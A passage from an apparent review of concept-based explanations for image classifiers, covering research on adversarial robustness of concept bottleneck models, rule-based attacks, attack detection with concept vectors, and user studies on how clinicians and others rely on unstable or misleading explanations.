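| Unstable | Unstable | She can rely on neither, but the changing grade at least reveals the problem. |

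An unstable grade with stable findings is not necessarily a serious fault. If the software rounds scores to whole grades, scores of 1.49 and 1.51 give different grades for practically the same knee. A stable grade with unstable findings is worse for the benefit applicant, because the authority can defend its decision with a reason that a second X-ray would not support.

### Robust labels and fragile concepts

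In *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) conclude that CBMs are inherently more robust than standard networks. They compared sequential and joint CBMs with standard networks that had the same layers but learned only the labels. Their attacks followed the gradient in small steps towards a wrong label, while keeping the change to each pixel below a limit ε.

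On handwritten digits, under attacks of strength ε above 0.1, the sequential CBM was 3.67 percentage points more accurate than the standard network. On birds it was 10.7 points more accurate at ε = 0.005, but the standard network was more accurate without an attack and for ε up to 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey level, too small for an ordinary image file to store. The stronger attacks, where the CBM was more accurate, are therefore more realistic.

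Adversarial training reversed the result on birds. The standard network then led by about 9 points, and it also did better against attack strengths and methods that the training had not included. The results on digits were mixed. A developer who expects attacks would probably use adversarial training anyway, so the claim of inherent robustness has limited practical value. Rasheed and colleagues tested ordinarily trained models with only one attack method, so the sequential CBM may have resisted the attack, or its gradients may only have misdirected the attack's search.

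Their theoretical argument is inconclusive, so the experiments are the only real evidence for the claim. They first measure vulnerability by the length of the output's gradient with respect to the image, and argue that a bottleneck must shorten it because g discards irrelevant variation. But the standard network consists of the same two parts, and which network has the shorter gradient depends on the weights that training produces. Their second measure is how much knowing the concepts, in addition to the image, reduces uncertainty about the label. For a finished CBM this reduction is always zero, because g computes the concepts from the image and they therefore add no information to it.

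Rasheed and colleagues also say that CBMs keep their "conceptual integrity" under attack, but they measured only label accuracy. Sinha, Huai and colleagues had held the label fixed and found the concepts fragile. The two results are compatible because a model can have a robust label and fragile concepts.

### A matched comparison on generated images

Zhang and colleagues treated the two findings as an apparent conflict and tried to resolve it in a September 2026 study. Their test images come from generators, networks that turn a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into a picture. Adding noise to the latent code changes the picture gradually and in no particular way, while switching one of the generator's own concepts, such as wing colour, changes a chosen property.

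Both classifiers in the comparison use the same pretrained ResNet-50. The standard one predicts the label directly. The CBM keeps that network frozen, reads concepts from its activations along directions much like CAVs, and predicts the label from those concepts. Zhang and colleagues used only images that both classifiers labelled the same way before any change, and counted the shared label as correct.

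They recorded the two concept measures from the formal criteria (how many of the generator's concepts change state, and how far the CBM's own concept outputs move) and the prediction flip rate, the share of labels that change. Only the movement of the CBM's concept outputs describes the explanation a user would see. The table gives some of the results for birds, for which the generator had 15 concepts.

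| Change to the image | Generator's concepts changed | Labels changed, standard network | Labels changed, CBM | Distance moved by the CBM's concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent noise, size 0.05 | 0.4 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 1.28 |
| Latent noise, size 0.3 | 2.1 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 3.26 |
| Latent noise, size 0.8 | 4.1 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 4.84 |
| One concept switched | 1 | 42.7% | 45.0% | 1.87 |
| Five concepts switched | 5 | 77.7% | 80.1% | 3.61 |
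| Ten concepts switched | 10 | 90.0% | 90.4% | 4.46 |

The CBM changed its label more often than the standard network in all nine settings tested, by up to about four percentage points. After correcting for nine comparisons, only the difference for five switched concepts remained significant (p = 0.032), and there is no obvious reason why five should be special. Each comparison used five random subsets of 200 images, which could overlap, so the p-values may exaggerate the evidence. Still, all nine differences were in the same direction, which suggests that on birds the bottleneck brought no gain in robustness against these random changes and possibly a small loss. Certificates for the labels are consistent with this. With noise of standard deviation 0.10, the average guaranteed radius in the latent code was 0.103 for the standard network and 0.092 for the CBM.

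The prediction flip rate counts correct label changes together with errors, so it measures sensitivity more than robustness. A bird with five of its 15 concepts switched may well belong to another species, in which case a classifier that keeps the old label is wrong. Even latent noise of size 0.3 changed two concepts on average.

Label changes followed the movement of the CBM's own concepts more closely than the number of generator concepts that changed. Latent noise of size 0.5 changed 3.15 of the generator's concepts and 87.8% of the CBM's labels. Switching five generator concepts changed fewer labels (80.1%) and moved the CBM's concepts a shorter distance (3.61, against 4.08 with the noise). Some relation like this is expected, because a CBM's label can change only through its concepts. Zhang and colleagues call the CBM's concepts comparatively stable because they moved so little, a distance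 of 4.46, when ten generator concepts changed. This is hard to accept, because that distance has no natural scale and 90% of the labels changed in the same setting.

RIVAL-10, the second dataset, has ten broad classes of animals and vehicles and 18 concepts. The strongest latent noise changed 8.4 of these concepts on average, but both classifiers changed only 0.02% of their labels. Switching ten concepts changed about 6% of each classifier's labels. The task is too easy to reveal a difference between the two classifiers. However, the CBM's labels stayed almost unchanged under the strongest noise while its own concept outputs moved by 1.93, so a developer who tested only the labels would have missed the change in concepts.

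To make the task harder, Zhang and colleagues added ten classes that resemble the original ones. At noise of size 0.3, the standard network then changed 8.0% of its labels and the CBM 6.1%. The researchers infer that bottlenecks are particularly useful for telling similar classes apart, but their other results contradict this. When they replaced ResNet-50 with DenseNet-161, the standard network changed 6.7% of its labels and the CBM 10.0%. With DenseNet-161, the CBM did worse on these classes at every noise level and for every number of switched concepts. The bottleneck also didn't help with bird species, which closely resemble one another.

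Vocabulary size had no consistent effect either. With ten concepts switched on the original ten classes, the CBM was slightly more stable than the standard network when there were 27 concepts and slightly less stable when there were 36. PixPNet, a classifier that explains its decisions by comparison with typical image parts, changed its bird labels more often than the standard network in all four reported settings. These results give little reason to expect an interpretable design to be robust without further measures.

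### Searching for the worst change

Random noise shows how classifiers respond to typical changes. Zhang and colleagues also ran a gradient-based attack through the whole system, including the generator, to find changes that produce a wrong label. The figures are the percentages of bird images that kept the right label.

| What the attack changes | Size limit | Standard network | CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
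| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent code | 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% |

The CBM withstood attacks on the latent code better and attacks on the concepts worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck filters out some irrelevant variation but also makes the label depend heavily on the concepts, which an attacker can target. This explanation is plausible, but it does not account for the CBM's slightly worse performance under random latent noise. Perhaps the bottleneck removes a few directions of extreme sensitivity that random noise rarely hits, or the attack's search may work less well on the CBM. The researchers describe the attack as a stress test rather than a direct comparison, and they do not report how its results varied between subsets.

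An attack on the generator's concepts has no direct counterpart for real photographs, because a camera image has no concept layer to edit. The closest equivalent would be to change the object itself, for example by repainting a traffic sign.

Both attacks were designed to change the label. Neither searched for images whose label stays the same while the explanation changes, the attack that worked so well for Sinha, Huai and colleagues. The study therefore offers much less guidance on keeping concepts stable than on why comparisons of label robustness disagree. Those comparisons disagree because results depend on the dataset, the underlying network, what the perturbation changes, and whether someone chooses the perturbation.

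Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real images may give different results from generated ones, and that their CBMs, built on frozen networks, may not represent CBMs trained as a whole. In the earlier studies, g was trained to detect the concepts. A frozen network learned its activations for another purpose, so its concept readings could be more or less stable than those of the knee model.

### Whether adversarial training steadies the explanation

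The hope that making a network robust would also make its explanations stable goes back to work on saliency maps, which mark the pixels that influence an output. By 2019, several groups had noticed that adversarially trained networks produce clearer maps, in which the marked pixels follow the outlines of objects. Etmann and others (2019) proved a related connection for linear models and found it weaker in neural networks. However, a clear map is not necessarily stable, and saliency maps don't refer to concepts.

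There is little evidence on concepts. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) compares the concepts found in pairs of networks trained on images of digits. Its concepts are sets of image regions that jointly affect the output, so they have no names. The share of one network's important concepts that also appeared in the other ranged from 0.61 to 0.95 with ordinary training and from 0.66 to 0.98 with adversarial training, depending on the threshold for "important". The gain was at most 0.05, and there was none at one of the six thresholds. Two pairs of networks are too few to show whether so small a difference would recur. The study also compares separately trained networks, whereas a radiologist needs the findings for one knee to agree between two exposures.

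Adversarial training on a CBM's label penalises changes in f(g(x)), so with weights (1, 1) it would not penalise an altered image that moves the findings from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9). Sinha, Huai and colleagues' defence instead trains the concepts themselves to resist perturbations, with considerable success but some loss of accuracy. This should also help the label, because stable concepts limit how far the score can move. If f isn't too steep, a developer who can use only one kind of adversarial training therefore has good reason to apply it to the concepts. Rasheed and colleagues trained their CBMs adversarially but reported only label accuracy, so it is unclear whether the concepts became more stable.

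TCAV explanations raise a different problem because they depend on the sign of the sensitivity. If adversarial training halved every gradient in a network, small changes to the activations would move the output half as much, but every sensitivity would keep its sign and every TCAV score would stay the same. Halving the gradient's length wouldn't prevent a sign flip if its direction changed enough between two exposures. Adversarial training would make a TCAV explanation more stable only if it also kept the gradient's direction more constant, and a test of the labels can't confirm that.

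A model's design may matter as well as its training. Sinha and Zhang compare ten CBM designs and credit only two with robustness to perturbations. None of the ten has all six desirable properties they list.

### Unusual concepts as a sign of attack

Concept explanations could also help make predictions more robust. Kim and colleagues suggested that TCAV scores might expose attacked inputs. Someone who alters an image until a network classifies it as a zebra may not control how "striped" and other related concepts affect the output. In the two examples Kim and colleagues tried, the scores for such concepts differed from those of ordinary zebra images. They proposed that analysts keep a secret collection of CAVs to raise alerts, and noted that the idea needed more extensive study.

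Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, examine how attacks on predictions affect the concepts inside a network. *Attack logics, not outputs* reports that earlier research found that attacked images significantly alter a network's internal mix of concepts. In a CBM without a side channel, an attack has to change the concepts to change the label, though if f is steep the change in concepts may be too small to notice.

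A useful alarm must also rarely go off on unaltered images. Suppose one image in 10,000 has been altered, and the alarm catches 90% of altered images but also goes off for 2% of the others. In 10,000 images it will raise about 200 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones. Mild image noise can replace many of the concepts some CBMs report, so an alarm that relied on such unstable concepts would raise many false alarms. An attacker who learns which CAVs the alarm uses can also search for an image that changes the label but keeps the readings from those CAVs normal.

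### Testing a network against rules about concepts

The proposal in *Attack logics, not outputs* to retrain networks on inputs that break a rule about concepts began in 2025 as a position paper without experiments. One of its rules is "if a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". The method reads each concept with a linear classifier, as TCAV does, and needs a truth value for the rule that can vary smoothly, so that a search can follow its gradient. With the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or", the truth value of the stop-sign rule is

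max(1 − min(red, octagonal), stop sign)

If the network's values are 0.9 for red, 0.8 for octagonal and 0.95 for stop sign, the rule has a value of 0.95. An altered image that lowers "stop sign" to 0.1 and leaves the concept values unchanged lowers the rule's value to 0.2, because the network's label now contradicts its concepts. The reverse rule, "if a sign is not octagonal, it is not a stop sign", detects images that the network still labels as stop signs but no longer recognizes as octagonal. A standard attack would not search for these images, because their label is still correct.

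The paper proves that the rule can't admit more successful attacks than an ordinary search for a wrong label, since a successful attack must change the label and also keep the concepts in place. This narrows the search, but it misses attacks that change the label and the concepts together. For example, if an altered image lowers both "octagonal" and "stop sign" to 0.1, the rule's value is 0.9, so the network counts as consistent even though the car drives past the stop sign.

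The 2026 version of *Attack logics, not outputs* adds experiments on digits, traffic signs and program code. In one test, the researchers pasted small coloured rectangles into the training images of traffic signs, using a different rectangle for each class, so that networks could learn to recognise the rectangle instead of the sign. They then retrained the networks on a mixture of clean and attacked images. The table shows F1 scores for this test, averaged over five runs. "Label attack" and "rule attack" refer to the images used for retraining. The last two columns show scores when a label attack alters the test images.

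| Network | Before retraining | After label attack | After rule attack | Under attack, after label attack | Under attack, after rule attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| M3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

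Retraining largely removed the reliance on rectangles, but the rules contributed little to this improvement. Their advantage over the label attack was at most 0.02. It was largest for ResNet-8, where it was still smaller than the variation between runs. As a control, the researchers retrained networks on images altered to satisfy the rules better, and these networks recovered about as well as those retrained with the label attack. The comparison does not include a network trained for longer on clean images, so some of the recovery may come from the extra training rather than the attacks.

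Networks retrained with label attacks scored better against label attacks than the rule-based networks in all 15 combinations of network and dataset, unsurprisingly, since they had been trained on the same kind of attack. The gap was negligible in some cases and large in others, such as the Vision Transformer above. The paper's description of the rule-based networks as mostly competitive is too generous where the gap was large.

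In the code experiment, a language model had to recognise security flaws, and the rule linked concepts such as a missing bounds check to a flaw. Retraining with rule attacks raised F1 from 0.569 to 0.587, again within the variation between runs, while retraining with label attacks lowered it to 0.423. The rules at least seem to have prevented some damage, although the 0.423 figure varied a great deal.

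The researchers themselves warn against judging a network by how often it satisfies the rules. A rule of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so a network that never detects red or octagonal shapes satisfies the stop-sign rule perfectly. A network that relies only on coloured rectangles can therefore still have high compliance.

Rule attacks also depend on the quality of the concept classifiers. An altered image may break a rule because the network's reasoning is flawed, or because the linear classifier that detects "octagonal" from the activations misclassifies the image. The experiments retrained the network but kept these classifiers fixed, so a classifier may no longer detect the concept it is named after. An engineer can check for both problems by refitting the classifiers with new example images and a new seed, then testing whether the same altered images still break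 the rule.

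## How people act on unstable or misleading explanations

An unstable explanation does harm only if its readers act on it. A radiologist who relies on unstable findings may overrule a correct grade or accept a wrong one. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) separates trust, an attitude towards a system, from reliance, the choice to follow it. It also cites evidence that explanations can increase reliance without helping people and systems make better decisions together. Accuracy, confidence and reliance on wrong advice can therefore change in different directions.

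### Four descriptions of one model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether an explanation can make people trust a model they would otherwise reject. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use earlier time in jail and missed court dates. They then built a model that relied on race and gender instead, and produced three sets of if-then rules to imitate it. Each set matched the model's predictions in 97% to 99% of the test cases.

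Of these students, 41 saw either the model's own rules or one of the imitations, chosen at random. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Imitation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Imitation | No | No | 70% |
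| Imitation | No | Yes | 88% |

The groups had only about ten students each, so the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance. The difference between those two groups and the others is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Rules that leave out race can reproduce the predictions of a model that uses it, because other facts about a defendant correlate with race. Similarly, joint-space narrowing could substitute for the clinic's marker if the two always appeared together.

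These explanations were rules rather than concepts, and the researchers chose them to mislead. But if a random seed had determined which set of rules a reader received, it would also have largely determined whether the reader approved the model. A reader who saw only one set could not have noticed this. Six other students could explore different explanations of the model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it. Six people are too few for a firm comparison, but the result suggests that access to several explanations helps.

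### When people notice a disagreement

Data scientists often see several explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, all of whom used feature attributions. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal under one method and against it under another. Two CAVs contradict each other in the same way when they give a sensitivity opposite signs.

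In a separate online study, 24 data scientists looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. The participants only said what they would do, so the study doesn't show how many bad decisions result. Having a favourite method also doesn't help people choose between two runs of that method.

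*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. Data scientists would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but they could also lose disagreement as a useful warning, because methods can agree and still be wrong.

Some evidence suggests that people rely less on a language model's answer when its explanation contains inconsistencies. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compares reactions to wrong answers from a language model. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained inconsistencies, but this was significantly less than when the explanations were consistent.

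The experiment included no correct answers with inconsistent explanations, so participants may have become more discerning or just more suspicious. General suspicion can increase errors. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and unstable explanations make doctors reject an extra tenth of its right answers and an extra tenth of its wrong ones, so that they avoid two errors but make eight new ones.

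Two further studies suggest that bad explanations can reduce trust. In *Understanding on the Edge* (2026), software engineers read explanations of test cases written by a language model, and even rare inconsistent or invented explanations raised doubts. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compares faithful and random explanations for classifiers that were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Neither kind increased the trust people reported, but with the 76% classifier, their behaviour showed the most trust when the explanations were faithful and the most mistrust when they were random.

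### Dermatologists who see the reasons for a diagnosis

The review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer. Most used images to explain a diagnosis, and only eight used text based on concepts familiar to dermatologists.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser et al., 2024) tested a system of this second kind with 116 clinicians. The system looks for characteristics such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. As with a CBM's grade, the diagnosis can stay the same while the reasons change, for example from grey patterns and white lines to black dots and thick branched lines. The experiment didn't test how clinicians would react to such a change.

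The clinicians diagnosed melanomas and harmless moles from photographs, first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named characteristics of the lesion and marked them on the image. Accuracy here is the average of two shares: the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that clinicians classified correctly.

| | Alone | Diagnosis shown | Diagnosis and explanation shown |
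|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The system's diagnosis alone clearly improved clinicians' accuracy, but adding the explanation had no significant further effect (p = 0.34). The explanation raised their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%. The added confidence is a doubtful benefit without added accuracy, since a doctor who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis is less likely to ask for a second opinion.

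Clinicians agreed with wrong advice 4.8 percentage points more often when they saw the explanations (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9), so the explanations may have made errors considerably more persuasive or had no such effect. Halving the width of that interval would require roughly four times as many clinicians, or many more wrong diagnoses for each clinician to judge. Clinicians always saw the explanation last, together with a display of the system's certainty, so practice or that display may account for some of the changes.

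Another remedy is to tell users when an explanation is unstable, but a small label saying that the findings vary might have as little effect as the certainty display did. On a scale of 1 to 10, clinicians' trust averaged 6.95 when the system was certain of its diagnosis and 6.96 when it was uncertain.

Doctors might not find it strange when a system's reasons change, either, because they often disagree about reasons themselves. When two clinicians chose characteristics for the same image, their choices had an average overlap of 0.28 on the Sørensen-Dice measure, which divides twice the number of shared items by the combined length of both lists. For a single pair of lists, that would be a Jaccard similarity of 0.16, lower than the 0.20 that Sinha, Huai and colleagues measured for bird concepts before and after an attack, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. A dermatologist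 whose colleagues regularly name different characteristics has little reason to suspect a fault when the system also names different ones.

A later experiment did find a gain in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists each diagnose 16 images twice, first with the system's diagnosis and then with an explanation as well. Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), which is less than half an additional correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Practice may have contributed, because they had already seen the images once, although the researchers cite evidence that doctors remember few medical images.

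The researchers think the better result may partly come from showing only the explanation with the highest confidence. This makes the screen easier to read, but it could also make the explanation less stable when two characteristics have nearly equal confidence.

Neither experiment closely resembles ordinary practice. In the eye-tracking study, all the images showed lesions that doctors had considered suspicious enough to biopsy, and half showed melanomas. The dermatologists also knew nothing about the patients.

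### People who can correct the concepts

CBMs let users do more than read the concepts. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, 2026) examined how this affects decisions in two experiments with 705 members of the public. One group classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and the other identified which of two sparrow species appeared in photographs. Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model classified correctly. The researchers limited the model to six concepts, such as "time pressure" or "striped chest", to avoid overloading people.

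| What the model showed | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76% | 73% |
| Label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

Adding concepts to the label did not significantly change overall accuracy in either experiment, but it did help with emails that the model misclassified. People who saw the concepts judged 68% of these correctly, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label (p = 0.047). The concepts seem to have reduced reliance on wrong advice, whereas in the melanoma study such reliance rose, if it changed at all. Most people have judged many emails, which may make a wrong concept such as "reply request" easier to spot.

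Users could recognise some errors but left most of them in place. They changed 33% of the wrong bird concepts and 5% of the correct ones, compared with 22% and 9% for emails. Over a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Those who did were 86% accurate on birds, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the label. They may have been more diligent, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because the same comparison showed no gain for emails.

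Experts used the feature differently in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), which included people with expertise in dermatology. About half of their changes corrected errors, and the rest adjusted a concept's value. They made fewer changes over time, apparently because they had formed an idea of how the model behaved, and they said they gave its predictions little weight. As Bogani and colleagues point out, the study had no expert group without concepts, so it can't show whether the concepts helped. An idea formed this way is also reliable only while the model behaves consistently. A radiologist who has learned that her software reads bone spurs well will stop checking them, and she may not notice if a new scanner makes that finding unreliable.

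The length of the list probably also affects whether people notice changes in an explanation. In the user study in *Clarity* (2026), people used displays of up to 70 concepts to judge whether a model was right. Few readers would notice if five of 70 entries changed between two images, but a change in one of six would be much easier to see.

### Concept errors behind a correct label

Bogani and colleagues also come closest to isolating the effect of incorrect concepts. In an exploratory analysis of the bird experiment, they took only the images that the model labelled correctly and counted how many of each image's six concepts were wrong. No image had more than two errors. For people who could not change the concepts, each additional error multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.72. In the fitted statistical model, a typical person's chance of classifying a typical image correctly drops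 from 96% with no concept errors to 93% with two.

The researchers take this as a sign that wrong concepts can lead people to reject correct predictions. The evidence is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.72 runs from 0.32 to 1.59, so the drop may be due to chance. The only significant result (p = 0.042) was the contrast with people who could change the concepts, for whom errors had little effect. The errors also weren't assigned at random, so images with two wrong concepts may have shown unusual birds that were harder to classify anyway.

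The analysis also concerns errors rather than instability. People can discover instability only by comparing two explanations. None of these studies varied the stability of a concept explanation while keeping the prediction the same. They used short tasks rather than audits, court cases or accidents, so they can't show how often an unstable explanation has changed a real decision.

### An experiment that would isolate stability

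Such an experiment could show radiologists two X-rays of each knee, taken a few minutes apart and given the same grade by a CBM. One group would see the same findings for both X-rays, another would see findings that differ between them, and a third would see only the grade.

The findings would have to be equally accurate in the first two groups, or the experiment would again measure the effect of errors. Suppose the model marks ten findings as present or absent and gets two wrong in every explanation. In the stable group, the same two are wrong both times. In the unstable group, two other findings are wrong the second time, so four of the ten marks change although the number of errors stays the same.

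Some of the grades should be correct and others wrong. If radiologists who see changing findings reject more wrong grades but no more correct ones, instability is a useful warning. If they reject more of both, it also leads them to reject good advice. If they reject no more of either, they either didn't notice the changes or ignore the findings, and eye tracking could help show which.

Researchers would need a different test for the benefit applicant's situation, because weeks may pass before she receives a second explanation. They could send volunteers a fictional refusal with one reason, let them gather evidence against it, and then give half of them a new reason at the hearing. It would be useful to measure how many volunteers give up and how many get a wrong decision corrected.
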